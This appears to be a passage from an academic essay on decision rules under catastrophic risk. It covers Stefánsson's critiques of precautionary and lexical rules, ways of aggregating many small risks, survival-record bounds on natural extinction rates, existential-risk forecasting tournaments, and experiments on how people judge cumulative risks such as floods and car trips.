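Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, rejects three of the premises in Peterson's proof, including the premise that the planner can list the possible outcomes. Some of the best-known cases used to argue for precaution were surprises, such as the damage that chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer and the link between mad cow disease and a fatal brain disease in people. Stefánsson accepts that his own results don't cover such cases, but points out that nobody has yet formulated a precise and plausible decision rule for them, cautious or otherwise.

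Boyer-Kassem also objects that Peterson's rule considers only the most likely catastrophe for each option. In his example, a repair team must fix a leaking nuclear plant by one of two methods. Suppose, for illustration, that the first method would kill the team if a certain device exploded, which has a 5 percent chance. The second would kill them if any of six devices exploded, each with a separate 2 percent chance. Peterson's rule compares 5 percent with 2 percent and favors the second method, which is more than twice as dangerous. If the planner instead treats the six explosions as one outcome with a 12 percent chance, the rule favors the first method.

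Stefánsson replies that decision theorists would normally merge the six cases, since they all lead to the same result. He concedes that other examples with several catastrophes could cause problems, so he applies the rule only where each option has one possible catastrophe. If a general precautionary principle implies the rule in those simple cases, a contradiction in them is enough to undermine that principle.

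Boyer-Kassem's most important objection is to the trade-off. He argues that precaution rests on the idea that some outcomes are too bad for ordinary benefits to make up for, so a proof that assumes the opposite is bound to find a contradiction. Daniel Steel's objection is narrower. Peterson had assumed that benefits could exactly balance an increase in risk, and Steel doubted that anyone could find that balance using rough categories such as "some evidence" and "good outcome". Stefánsson's version answers Steel, because it only requires benefits at least large enough to make up for the added risk. It doesn't answer people who reject every trade-off, and Stefánsson admits that he has little hope of persuading them.

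In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Stewart (2024) tries to make the conflict harder to escape by dropping the assumption that a planner can rank all the options. One of his results concerns a simpler rule that treats options with the same chance of catastrophe as equally acceptable. Suppose policy X has a 10 percent chance of killing 99 percent of people and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, and policy Y has those chances reversed. Both have a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, so the rule permits either, although X is clearly better.

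Stewart's other result is less damaging to defenders of precaution. He assumes only that in at least one pair of options, the planner may choose the one with the "sufficiently" greater risk. He thinks this is very hard to deny because it concerns a single pair, but Peterson's rule forbids exactly that choice, so a defender can reject the assumption and still accept small trade-offs. Stefánsson's first proof is more troubling because it starts from small trade-offs and reaches the contradiction in steps.

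Stewart also suggests applying trade-offs first and caution second. When the probabilities are uncertain, the planner keeps every option that has the highest expected value on at least one reasonable estimate, then chooses the one whose lowest expected value across those estimates is highest. This gives precaution a coherent role, but the result can still depend on whether the planner judges choices singly or together.

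For example, suppose the chance that a scientific theory is correct is somewhere between 20 and 80 percent. One policy gains 10 units if the theory is correct and loses 5 if it is wrong, and another does the reverse. A cautious planner who judges options by their expected value on the least favorable estimate will do nothing when considering either policy alone, because that value is −2. The same planner will adopt both policies when considering them together, because the pair gains 5 units whether or not the theory is correct.

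### Ranking catastrophe above ordinary goods

Another response is to give up trade-offs altogether. Steel, Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches propose a "lexical" rule. As Stefánsson (2024) explains it in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, a planner should choose the option with the lowest probability of catastrophe, and consider ordinary costs and benefits only if two options have exactly the same probability.

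The lexical rule always ranks the options, and its rankings are never circular. When the hazards are independent, it also gives the same result whether choices are judged singly or together, because lowering the risk in one part lowers the total risk. In the four-sector example, it would keep the strict safety rules both in each sector and in the economy as a whole. *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle* (2023) extends the approach to dividing resources among several possible catastrophes. If the catastrophes are equally bad and more than one can occur, the planner minimizes the expected number of them. If one catastrophe would make everything after it irrelevant, the planner minimizes its probability.

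This consistency requires extreme caution. Almost any two policies differ slightly in their estimated chance of causing human extinction, so ordinary benefits would rarely decide between them. Applied to extinction, the lexical rule implies Bostrom's maxipok, which he offers only as a rule of thumb. Bartha and DesRoches defend the lexical rule partly on similar practical grounds, arguing that a simple rule that puts catastrophe first may lead to better decisions when nobody can estimate the probabilities and values well enough to calculate expected value.

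Stefánsson's "trilemma" is that the lexical rule must have at least one of three flaws. Suppose a government regards 10,000 patients needing intensive care as a catastrophe. Its advisers agree that avoiding a lockdown would lead to at most 9,999, so a large enough economic gain could justify avoiding it. Then an unreliable adviser predicts 10,000. If the government thinks there is any chance that this adviser is right, no economic gain can justify avoiding the lockdown, even though the new prediction is only one patient higher.

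The government could reply that the line between a bad outcome and a catastrophe is vague, so one more patient never turns one into the other. Suppose there is a long series of policies, each leading to one more patient than the one before and enough extra income to make up for it. The government prefers each policy to its predecessor. But if the first leads to 5,000 patients and the last to 15,000, which is clearly a catastrophe, it must also prefer the first policy to the last, and its preferences are circular again. It could avoid the circle by saying that, for some pairs of neighboring policies in the vague range, it may not choose either one. But then it has no permissible choice when those two are the only policies available.

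The same problem arises for the probability of extinction, even though the line between surviving and not surviving is fairly sharp. In 2008, critics warned that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. CERN, the laboratory that built it, concluded that there was no danger. Stefánsson thinks CERN was right to go ahead but could not have been absolutely certain that the experiment was safe. Under the lexical rule, the slightest doubt would have been a decisive reason to abandon it, whatever its benefits.

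Ignoring risks below some tiny probability doesn't fully fix the lexical rule, because a precise cutoff makes a minute change in probability decisive and a vague one leads back to circles or paralysis. Stefánsson accepts that the rule might still work better than its rivals in practice, since his examples require unrealistically fine comparisons. For existential risk, the requirement to abandon an experiment over the slightest doubt seems the most serious of the three flaws, because it arises without a long, artificial series of options.

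### Ignoring tiny risks

*How to Model Lexical Priority* (Smith 2025) shows that a cutoff also makes the decision depend on how finely someone describes the outcomes. Suppose a planner ignores any outcome with a probability below one in five million. A pile of ten million pills contains ten poisoned ones, and the rest cure headaches. The chance that a pill taken at random is poisoned is one in a million, which is too high to ignore. But if each poisoned pill counts as a separate outcome, each has a probability of one in ten million, so the planner ignores them all. If each harmless pill also counts separately, every outcome falls below the cutoff and the planner has nothing left to evaluate.

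Expected value does not have this problem if the value of a broad outcome equals the average value of its more specific versions, weighted by their probabilities. Ten chances of one in ten million then count as much as one chance in a million.

Smith suggests deciding which outcomes to ignore by how abnormal they would be, that is, how much special explanation they would need. If someone spends an hour unprotected in a quarantine ward, catching the disease would need no special explanation. Neither would catching it in any particular second, although the probability for each second is tiny. Dividing the hour into seconds therefore doesn't make the danger ignorable.

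This solves the problem of subdivision, but it doesn't limit how much risk can accumulate. On Smith's account, the possibility that at least one of several things happens is only as abnormal as the least abnormal of them. If, for each of a thousand approvals, a resulting catastrophe would be abnormal enough to ignore, a planner may also ignore the possibility that at least one of them causes a catastrophe. If each approval carries an independent risk of 0.1 percent, the probability of at least one catastrophe is 63 percent.

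### Precaution in setting up the problem

Stefánsson's proofs concern rules for choosing among options. He says that the philosopher Katie Steele and some others think the precautionary principle should instead encourage caution in setting up a decision problem. The proofs do not affect that view.

In Steele's view, a precautionary official might ask which outcomes the analysis has left out, whether there are safer alternatives, and which later decisions the current one makes more likely.

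But better framing doesn't determine which option to choose. The official still needs expected value, a threshold or some other rule, so Steele's approach avoids the contradictions partly by leaving the choice to that rule. Different officials could also frame the same decision differently and all claim to be cautious.

### The same problem in ethics

Risks are also hard to add up under moral rules that forbid certain acts absolutely. Many people think, for example, that it is always wrong to kill an innocent person intentionally. Jackson and Smith, in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, ask how such a rule applies when nobody can be certain whether someone is innocent. They imagine a skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, who may or may not be acting on purpose.

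A natural answer is that shooting is permissible if the skier is likely enough to be guilty. Suppose the limit is a 5 percent chance of innocence, and there are two skiers on different slopes, each with an independent 4 percent chance of being innocent. Shooting each skier is permissible on its own, but there is a 7.8 percent chance that at least one is innocent, so shooting both seems to be forbidden.

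Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that the prohibition protects individuals, so what matters is what each person is entitled to object to. Each skier can object to a 4 percent chance of dying innocent. The two skiers together are not a further person who could object to the 7.8 percent. So if it is permissible to shoot each skier, it is permissible to shoot both.

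The reply works when the risks fall on different people. Suppose a hundred factories each pose an independent 0.1 percent risk of destroying a different town. The chance that at least one town will be destroyed is 9.5 percent, but nobody faces more than a 0.1 percent risk. But if a hundred technologies each carry an independent 0.1 percent risk of human extinction, everyone alive faces the full 9.5 percent.

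Existential risks are nearly always of this second kind, because the same people are exposed to all of them. A person could reasonably object to the whole series even if no single approval gave them much reason to complain. Focusing on individuals therefore supports judging existential risks together, although it supports judging the acts separately in the skier case. This focus doesn't settle who should answer the objection when a different official made each decision.

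### When expected value depends on the unit

Expected-value reasoning gives the same result whether we judge choices separately or together, if each choice adds a fixed amount of value whatever else happens. Choices that affect human survival don't quite meet this condition, because extinction also destroys the benefits of every other choice.

Suppose the future is worth 1,000 units. Each of a hundred approvals would add 1.1 units if humanity survives, but carries an independent 0.1 percent risk of extinction. Judged alone, each approval has an expected value of about 0.1 units. Adding these values gives about 9.9 units for all hundred, but their combined expected value is only about 4.3. The best number to approve is 90, because each approval gives humanity a little more to lose, and after 90 the added risk outweighs the gain. Separate evaluation therefore greatly exaggerates the benefits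 here, but it loses only about 0.05 units by approving all hundred instead of 90.

The error is more serious when hazards interact. Suppose two chemicals are each worth 10 units alone, but using both creates a 5 percent chance of losing 1,000 units. Using both then has an expected value of −30 units. An official who knows the first chemical is already in use will reject the second, since adding it would lower expected value by 40 units. But if two agencies each decide on one chemical at the same time, and each assumes the other will reject its chemical, they will approve both.

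With this kind of interaction, the agencies can decide separately as long as each knows what the other has done. Projects that are worthwhile only in combination, such as removing two very large extinction risks, are harder because the first agency will not act unless it expects the second to follow. Large projects can also change one another's value without any physical interaction. In Martin and Pindyck's model, for example, averting one catastrophe makes averting the next less valuable.

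### Choosing a unit

The table compares five possible units for a government that wants to limit the risk of catastrophe.

| Unit | Feasibility | Consistency of a risk limit | Who controls the choices | Interacting hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single act | High, since it needs only one estimate | Low, because many small risks can pass | Usually one official | Missed unless the official takes other acts into account |
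| Policy | Moderate, since it needs a forecast of how often people will use the policy | Better, but a government can split one policy into several | Usually one agency or legislature | Covered within the policy |
| Set of policies | Low for large sets, because each new policy doubles the number of combinations | Good within the set | Several agencies or countries | Covered within the set |
| Period | Moderate if someone can estimate total risk | Good within the period, but the limit starts afresh in the next | One government for short periods, several for long ones | Covered unless the harm appears after the period ends |
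| Whole trajectory | Very low | Complete in principle, since no wider unit remains | Nobody | All covered in principle |

No unit does best on every test. Widening the unit makes it harder to evade a limit by splitting a risky project into smaller ones, but it makes the risk harder to estimate and leaves fewer people able to enforce the limit. A whole trajectory is a useful unit for asking what would be best for humanity but a poor one for regulation, because no government can commit all its successors to a plan.

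How many choices to evaluate together depends on the hazards. If two technologies could each cause a local accident but together could cause a global catastrophe, a government should evaluate them together even if different agencies regulate them. If their risks are independent, the agencies mainly need a way to limit the total risk.

One way to apply a risk limit to a group of policies is to require a minimum benefit for each unit of risk they add. Suppose a government wants to keep total risk from new technologies below 1 percent. It could tell its agencies to approve a technology only if it brings at least a certain amount of benefit for each 0.01 percentage points of added risk. If the approved risks rise too fast, the government raises the required benefit. Officials can then judge one application at a time without foreseeing every later one, which makes their task much easier than that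 of Stefánsson's planner.

The price would not guarantee that the total stays below 1 percent, because the government might underestimate the number of good applications or the risk of each. It would also require agencies to compare benefits with risks, which some defenders of precaution want to avoid. A price for each technology would not cover dangers that arise only from using several together, so the government would still need to examine those combinations.

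## Historical records and expert forecasts

Anyone who wants to limit total risk needs estimates of the hazards that make it up. For natural hazards they can use the long record of human survival, but for new technologies they have to rely mostly on forecasts.

### What humanity's survival rules out

Nobody can measure the extinction rate of *Homo sapiens* directly, because the species has never gone extinct. Adding up the known natural dangers, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, would leave out any that scientists haven't discovered. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, instead use how long humanity has survived, which reflects all natural dangers, including undiscovered ones.

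At a constant natural hazard rate of one in 87,000 a year, humans would have had a 10 percent chance of lasting the 200,000 years since the date of early fossils in Ethiopia. At one in 14,000 a year, the chance would have been about one in a million. The first rate is therefore doubtful and the second almost impossible. A longer record gives a tighter bound:

| Record | Years survived | Annual rate that gives a 10% chance of lasting that long | Annual rate that gives a one-in-a-million chance |
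|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, from fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, from fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| The genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The 10 percent is the chance of surviving that long if the rate is correct, not the chance that the rate is correct. The last row is less secure than it looks because it counts the survival of a whole genus, even though several of its species died out. Over a century, the bounds in the table range from about 0.01 percent to 0.7 percent.

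People can study their past only if their ancestors survived, which is an objection to using humanity's survival record to estimate risk. If every species needed exactly 200,000 years to develop science, all scientists would find that their species had survived at least that long, however dangerous those years had been, so they could not infer the danger from the record.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of how long a species takes to develop science. If science develops by chance and could develop early, the correction is small. Even if the expected wait is billions of years, the 10 percent bound for modern humans rises only from 1.2 to 1.9 in 100,000 a year. At a high extinction rate, the few species that developed science would have done so unusually fast, so their record of survival would be short. For example, with an extinction rate of one in 1,000 a year and an expected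 wait of a million years, those species would typically need only about 1,000 years.

The bias becomes severe only if early science is practically impossible. A species that faced an extinction risk of one in 10,000 a year and needed a fixed 200,000 years to develop science would have about one chance in 485 million of surviving that long (the paper gives one in 200 million). Snyder-Beattie and colleagues argue that anyone who accepts such unlikely survival should also allow that science could have come early. They point out that people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools up to 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behavior became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

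Other records are consistent with the bound. The highest cited estimate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, and the median hominin species lasted about 970,000 years after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. Asteroids at least five kilometers across hit Earth about once every six million years. By one estimate, supervolcanoes erupt once every 17,000 years. If every eruption caused extinction, that rate would exceed all but the loosest bound in the table. But the most severe eruption of the past two million years happened 74,000 years ago, and communities in South Africa thrived before and after it, so most such eruptions probably don't threaten extinction.

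### Why the bound doesn't cover new technologies

The bound covers only dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk over human history. We can apply the same method to nuclear weapons, which have existed for 81 years. An extinction rate of 2.8 percent a year would have given humanity a 10 percent chance of surviving that long, so the record rules out very little. At that rate, the chance of surviving another century would be about 6 percent.

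Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suspect that human-made risks are much larger than natural ones. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, his lower figure implies an extinction risk of one in 3,000 that year, more than four times the loosest upper bound on the annual risk from natural causes. Kennedy's odds and the one-in-a-thousand figure are both guesses, but they show that human-made risk can exceed the natural rate even if a nuclear war is very unlikely to cause extinction.

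Modern conditions can also make a natural hazard worse, for instance when travel spreads a disease. The bound still helps a little. Anyone who claims that natural disease has more than a one in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must also believe that modern conditions have multiplied the natural risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 on the tightest bound.

### The forecasting tournament

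The most detailed forecasts of human-made risks come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, roughly half superforecasters and half experts on the hazards. According to Clancy, participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organizers then merged teams of superforecasters with teams of experts, and later showed each merged team the other teams' work. Participants could revise their forecasts at each stage.

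The organizers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes for accuracy, so for forecasts beyond 2030 they used "reciprocal scoring", which rewarded participants for predicting what other superforecasters and experts would say. This encourages people to think about the evidence others will find convincing, but it rewards agreement with the group even if the group is wrong.

The table gives median forecasts from a summary by Hadshar and the institute. Here, a catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction includes any fall in population to below 5,000. The pathogen figures come from a separate survey conducted after the tournament.

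| Hazard and group | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Extinction by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI, experts on AI | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens, superforecasters | – | – | 0.8% | – | – | 0.01% |
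| Natural pathogens, superforecasters | – | – | 1% | – | – | 0.0018% |
| Other natural hazards, superforecasters | 0.0026% | 0.015% | 0.05% | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% |
| All hazards, superforecasters | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% |

For all hazards together, the experts' medians by 2100 were 20 percent for catastrophe and 6 percent for extinction.

The ranking of hazards depends on which outcome one wants to prevent. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. When the organizers asked how to spend an extra $10,000 on reducing existential risk, both groups gave AI the largest share.

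The two groups also disagreed about timing. The experts put more than a third of this century's AI extinction risk before 2050, and the superforecasters only about 8 percent. A policy that halved the risk from AI until 2050 and then lapsed would remove about 0.55 percentage points of extinction risk by the experts' median forecasts and 0.015 by the superforecasters'. This is a 37-fold difference, although their totals for the century differ only eightfold.

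Forecasts for engineered pathogens show a similar split. Clancy reports that the experts' median estimate of the chance that one will kill more than 1 percent of humanity is 1.22 percent by 2030, 8 percent by 2050 and 10.25 percent by 2100. Those figures imply an annual risk of about 0.36 percent between 2030 and 2050 and 0.05 percent afterwards, which looks like a time of perils. The superforecasters' medians imply a nearly steady risk of 0.05 to 0.06 percent a year from 2030 on. These annual figures are rough because the median forecasts for two dates may come from different people.

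### How far to trust the forecasts

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that four months of argument barely narrowed the gap between participants' forecasts. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions that no one could check soon. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried the others were.

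The format may also have contributed. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, several participants complained that written exchanges were slow and made it hard to explore disagreements. Readers also noted that about half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and that 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The experts who took part may therefore have been more worried about existential risk than experts in general.

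Very small probabilities are hard to elicit. In a related survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when asked for percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect was probably weaker among tournament participants, but nobody had tested that. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found that ten of 161 forecasters put the risk of extinction from nuclear war at exactly zero.

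The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* examines 38 of the tournament's short-term questions that now have answers. Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated progress in AI. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, a result the experts had given an 8.6 percent chance and the superforecasters 2.3 percent. But both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and they were about equally accurate overall.

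People who did well on these questions were no more or less worried about extinction than people who did badly, so the results don't show which group to believe about 2100. They do suggest that any danger from AI may come earlier than the 2022 forecasts imply, particularly those from superforecasters.

### Newer forecasts

Later forecasts divide risk in other ways. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, who could revise their answers after seeing the group's. They estimated the chance that each of 24 kinds of AI risk would cause catastrophic harm within five years, such as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. If current trends continued, they gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 percent chance. If governments and companies took practical precautions, only five stayed above 10 percent, including dangerous capabilities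 and the centralization of power.

These thresholds are far below existential catastrophe, since a single severe hurricane can cost $100 billion. The study does at least cover what precautions would achieve, unlike the tournament's main forecasts. But separate figures for each kind of risk aren't enough to calculate the total risk. If 18 risks each had a 10 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be 85 percent if they were independent and 10 percent if they always happened together.

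A list of hazards can also be incomplete. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, estimated the chances of events that could precede an existential catastrophe and added a category for anything not listed. Four forecasters gave that category between 15 and 30 percent, with a geometric mean of 21 percent.

Risk estimates are much less useful when they don't specify a period. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models a question from a survey of AI researchers, but the question doesn't give one. A 10 percent risk spread over 50 years is a hazard rate of about 0.2 percent a year, and over 1,000 years it is about 0.01 percent. The models also learned from much of the same human writing, so their similar answers are not 241 independent pieces of evidence.

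### One set of forecasts, several futures

Nearly all these forecasts stop at 2100 or earlier, so any longer-term estimate needs an assumption about how the hazard changes after that. Suppose extinction risk by 2100 is 1 percent, as the superforecasters say, or 6 percent, as the experts say. The table extends both figures to the year 3000 in three ways.

| Hazard rate after 2100 | Total risk by 3000, from 1% by 2100 | Total risk by 3000, from 6% by 2100 |
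|---|---|---|
| Falls to the natural rate of 1 in 870,000 a year | 1.1% | 6.1% |
| Stays at this century's average | 12% | 54% |
| Rises each century by the amount of this century's average | 51% | 99% |

All three shapes fit the forecasts for 2100 exactly. For someone who starts from 1 percent, the choice of shape changes the answer about 46-fold, more than the sixfold disagreement between the groups.

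A 2026 study by Sepulveda-Jimenez makes this comparison using three more elaborate models of how likely civilization is to suffer an unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years. The first includes a time of perils. In the second, the world moves at random between conditions, and any of several competing hazards can cause a collapse. In the third, the hazard depends on how AI capabilities and governance develop.

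The study ties the natural rate to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' bound, then updates its assumptions about the other rates using the tournament's extinction forecasts. The median chance of collapse ranges from about 1 to about 49 percent across the models. This range is wider than the uncertainty within any one model, and Sepulveda-Jimenez concludes that a single figure for long-run risk mostly reflects the modeler's assumptions.

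The lowest figure is labelled "post-alignment", so it seems to apply to a world where people have already aligned AI. That would be a large assumption about the world, in addition to a choice of mathematical form, so part of the range may come from comparing different situations. The simpler table shows that the general conclusion doesn't depend on this figure.

The study also has to connect forecasts of extinction with a model of collapse, which could happen without extinction. If forecasters give extinction a 1 percent chance, the chance of collapse could be 2 percent, with half of collapses ending in extinction, or 10 percent, with a tenth ending that way. Sepulveda-Jimenez finds that the forecasts barely change the initial assumption about how often collapse leads to extinction, because both combinations fit them equally well.

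How much the hazard rate matters depends on the model. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) simulates civilizations that can collapse and recover, and varies one assumption at a time. The rate of outside catastrophes has the largest effect of any assumption in only one of the seven scenarios prone to collapse.

### What the formal models still lack

The data constrain the natural rate best. The tightest upper bound is about 0.01 percent a century, so natural hazards alone don't rule out the very safe futures in which risk reduction has its highest value in Thorstad's models. This century's human-made risk is much less certain, but the forecasts provide a range to test.

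Thorstad's results depend mainly on how long the dangerous period lasts and how much risk remains afterwards. Hadshar reports a little evidence on this from a follow-up survey of the tournament's participants, who estimated extinction risk assuming that AI able to replace human labor arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' medians were 1 percent by 2100 and 3 percent by 2200, so they expected about twice as much risk in the next century as in the rest of this one. The experts' medians were 6 and 7 percent, so they expected most of the danger before 2100. Only 23 experts answered, and nobody has a track record of forecasting two centuries ahead.

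The data are even less informative about how one hazard affects another. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons, but this correlation between opinions could arise even if every participant thought the hazards were independent. For example, a pessimist might put two hazards at 10 percent each, and an optimist might put them at 1 percent each.

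Someone who can't decide between the pessimist and the optimist should treat the hazards as somewhat correlated, because evidence that the pessimist is right about one would make the other look more likely too. If the pessimist and the optimist are equally credible, the chance that both catastrophes occur is about 0.5 percent, compared with 0.3 percent if the hazards are treated as independent risks of 5.5 percent each.

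Comparing the total with its parts doesn't reveal the correlation either. The superforecasters' medians for extinction from the separate hazards add up to about 0.47 percent, less than half their median of 1 percent for all hazards. In Ord's arithmetic, overlap between hazards makes the total smaller than the sum. The superforecasters' total could be larger even if the hazards overlap substantially, because it may include dangers missing from the list and because medians need not add up. If one forecaster gives AI 1 percent and nuclear war zero, a second does the reverse, and a third gives both zero, the median for each hazard is zero while the median total is 1 percent.

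Forecasters could address the problem more directly by estimating the chance of an engineered pandemic with and without a war between great powers. These estimates would still be judgments, but they would provide the conditional probabilities needed to model combined hazards.

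## Experiments on how people judge repeated risks

The tournament experts forecast a 6 percent chance of extinction by 2100, which is equivalent to about 0.08 percent a year if the hazard rate is constant. In experiments on more familiar dangers, people took a risk less seriously when they saw only the figure for the shorter period.

### Risk per trip and risk per lifetime

In the 1970s few American motorists wore seat belts, although most knew that belts worked. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, suspected that drivers considered the risk of only one trip at a time. By their estimate, about one trip in 3.5 million ended in a death and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. Over 50 years of driving, or about 40,000 trips, the chance of death is about 1 percent and the chance of a disabling injury about 33 percent.

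Researchers randomly assigned 79 people, mostly students, to read the risk figures for one car trip or for a lifetime of 40,000 trips. Of the 41 who read the single-trip figures, four (10 percent) expected to change how often they wore a seat belt. In the lifetime group, 39 percent expected to wear one more often. Support for a law requiring seat belts or air bags was 54 percent in the single-trip group and 78 percent in the lifetime group. With so few participants, the true gap in support could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 44 percentage points.

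The single-trip group also read that belts were "just not necessary", while the lifetime group read that they were "quite important", so some of the gap may come from this advice rather than the period. Slovic and colleagues measured only opinions and intentions, and they warned that repeated safe trips might make the effect fade.

Buckling a seat belt takes the same few seconds on every trip, so over a lifetime the effort grows about as fast as the risk. Someone who weighed the effort against the risk should make the same choice for one trip as for 40,000. The choices differ if people ignore probabilities below a certain level, and an experiment with a farm management game suggests that they do. Players could insure against five hazards with the same expected loss. Only 33 percent insured against a 0.2 percent chance of losing $247,500, and with it the farm, but 73 percent insured against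 a 25 percent chance of losing $1,980.

### Flood risk over one year and over thirty

In *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication*, Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006) found a similar effect for floods. In two of their three studies, people who read about the risk of a flood within a longer period, such as 30 years, perceived more danger than those who read about the risk within one year.

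People who perceive more danger don't always pay for protection. Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, tested this with money at stake. Participants started with $95 or the equivalent in play money, and about one in a hundred received a payment based on their choices. In each round they could pay a small premium or accept a 1 percent chance of a much larger loss. Some saw only the 1 percent figure, while others saw the 26 percent chance of at least one loss in 30 rounds. The table gives the estimated share who chose protection in the first round.

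| Experiment | Participants | Saw the 1-round risk | Saw the 30-round risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract gamble | 1,076 | 58% | 70% |
| Flood insurance | 2,076 | 62% | 77% |
| Flood insurance, with losses carried over to later rounds | 1,051 | 56% | 68% |
| Flood insurance, residents of flood-prone US counties | 1,019 | 72% | 78% |
| Flood insurance, comparing five different periods | 1,081 | 56% | 73% |

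The difference persisted over 15 rounds, even though participants learned after each round whether a loss had occurred. The main exception was among residents of flood-prone counties, for whom the difference disappeared for one round after a simulated flood. The difference was also smallest in this group, perhaps because so many of them bought insurance whichever figure they saw.

Making the period longer than five years added little. Compared with the one-year figure, a 5 percent chance over five years raised insurance purchases by 14 percentage points and an 87 percent chance over 200 years raised them by 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a further experiment with 2,303 people, Chaudhry and colleagues varied the probability and the period separately. An 87 percent chance of a flood over ten years implies an annual risk of about 18 percent, while the same chance over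 200 years implies about 1 percent. They estimated that about 82 percent of people would buy insurance when the period was ten years and 61 percent when it was 200. People took the period into account but still responded strongly to the 87 percent figure.

The 30-round figure may not have been the better guide to the decision, because participants knew they would play fewer than 25 rounds and could choose again in each one. The premium usually equaled the expected loss, so either choice was reasonable. When Chaudhry and colleagues raised the premium to nearly three times the expected loss, fewer people bought insurance, but stating the risk over the longer period still raised purchases by about 14 percentage points. Stating a risk over a longer period can therefore lead people to buy overpriced protection as well as protection they need.

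Averaged over all rounds, residents of flood-prone counties who saw both the one-year and the 30-year risk bought insurance 3 percentage points more often than people who saw only the one-year risk, and about 2 percentage points less often than people who saw only the 30-year risk.

Stating a risk over a fixed period can also mislead people once the period ends. Purchases dipped just after round five among people shown the five-year risk, and just after round ten among those shown the ten-year risk. Some seemed to think they were safe, although the chance of a flood in the next round was still 1 percent. This is a worse mistake than disregarding the past risks that Thoma discusses, because the danger they overlooked was still ahead.

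### How well people add up small risks

People who see only an annual risk have to work out the longer-term risk themselves. In *Cumulative risk judgments and choice*, De La Maza, Azevedo and colleagues (2017) asked people in an online survey to judge the chance of at least one flood over a long period and to make choices about insurance. They randomized which task came first. The judgments fell into two clusters, severe underestimates and moderate overestimates.

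Two simple errors would produce this pattern. If the risk is 1 percent a year, someone who ignores the accumulation might still say 1 percent for 30 years, far below the correct 26 percent. Someone who multiplies 1 percent by 30 gets 30 percent, which is only slightly too high. For the hundred approvals discussed earlier, multiplying gives 10 percent instead of 9.5. Ignoring accumulation is therefore the more serious error when risks are small. Reporting only the average judgment could hide this, because severe underestimates and moderate overestimates partly cancel out.

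People who underestimated the long-term risk also made riskier choices. That correlation doesn't prove that bad arithmetic caused the choices, since people who are comfortable with risk might also tend to give low estimates. De La Maza and colleagues recommend giving people the cumulative figure, and argue that annual figures can expose them to harm they would not accept if fully informed. A cumulative figure corrects the arithmetic, but the experiment with overpriced insurance shows that not every extra purchase it prompts is a better decision.

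### One gamble or a hundred

Grouping risks can also make people more willing to take them. The economist Paul Samuelson offered a colleague a coin toss that would win $200 or lose $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. Together, the hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and about a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money overall.

His two answers are hard to reconcile if he would refuse a single bet however much he had already won or lost. He would then refuse the hundredth bet when he came to it, which leaves a series of 99. He would refuse the ninety-ninth for the same reason, and so on back to the first.

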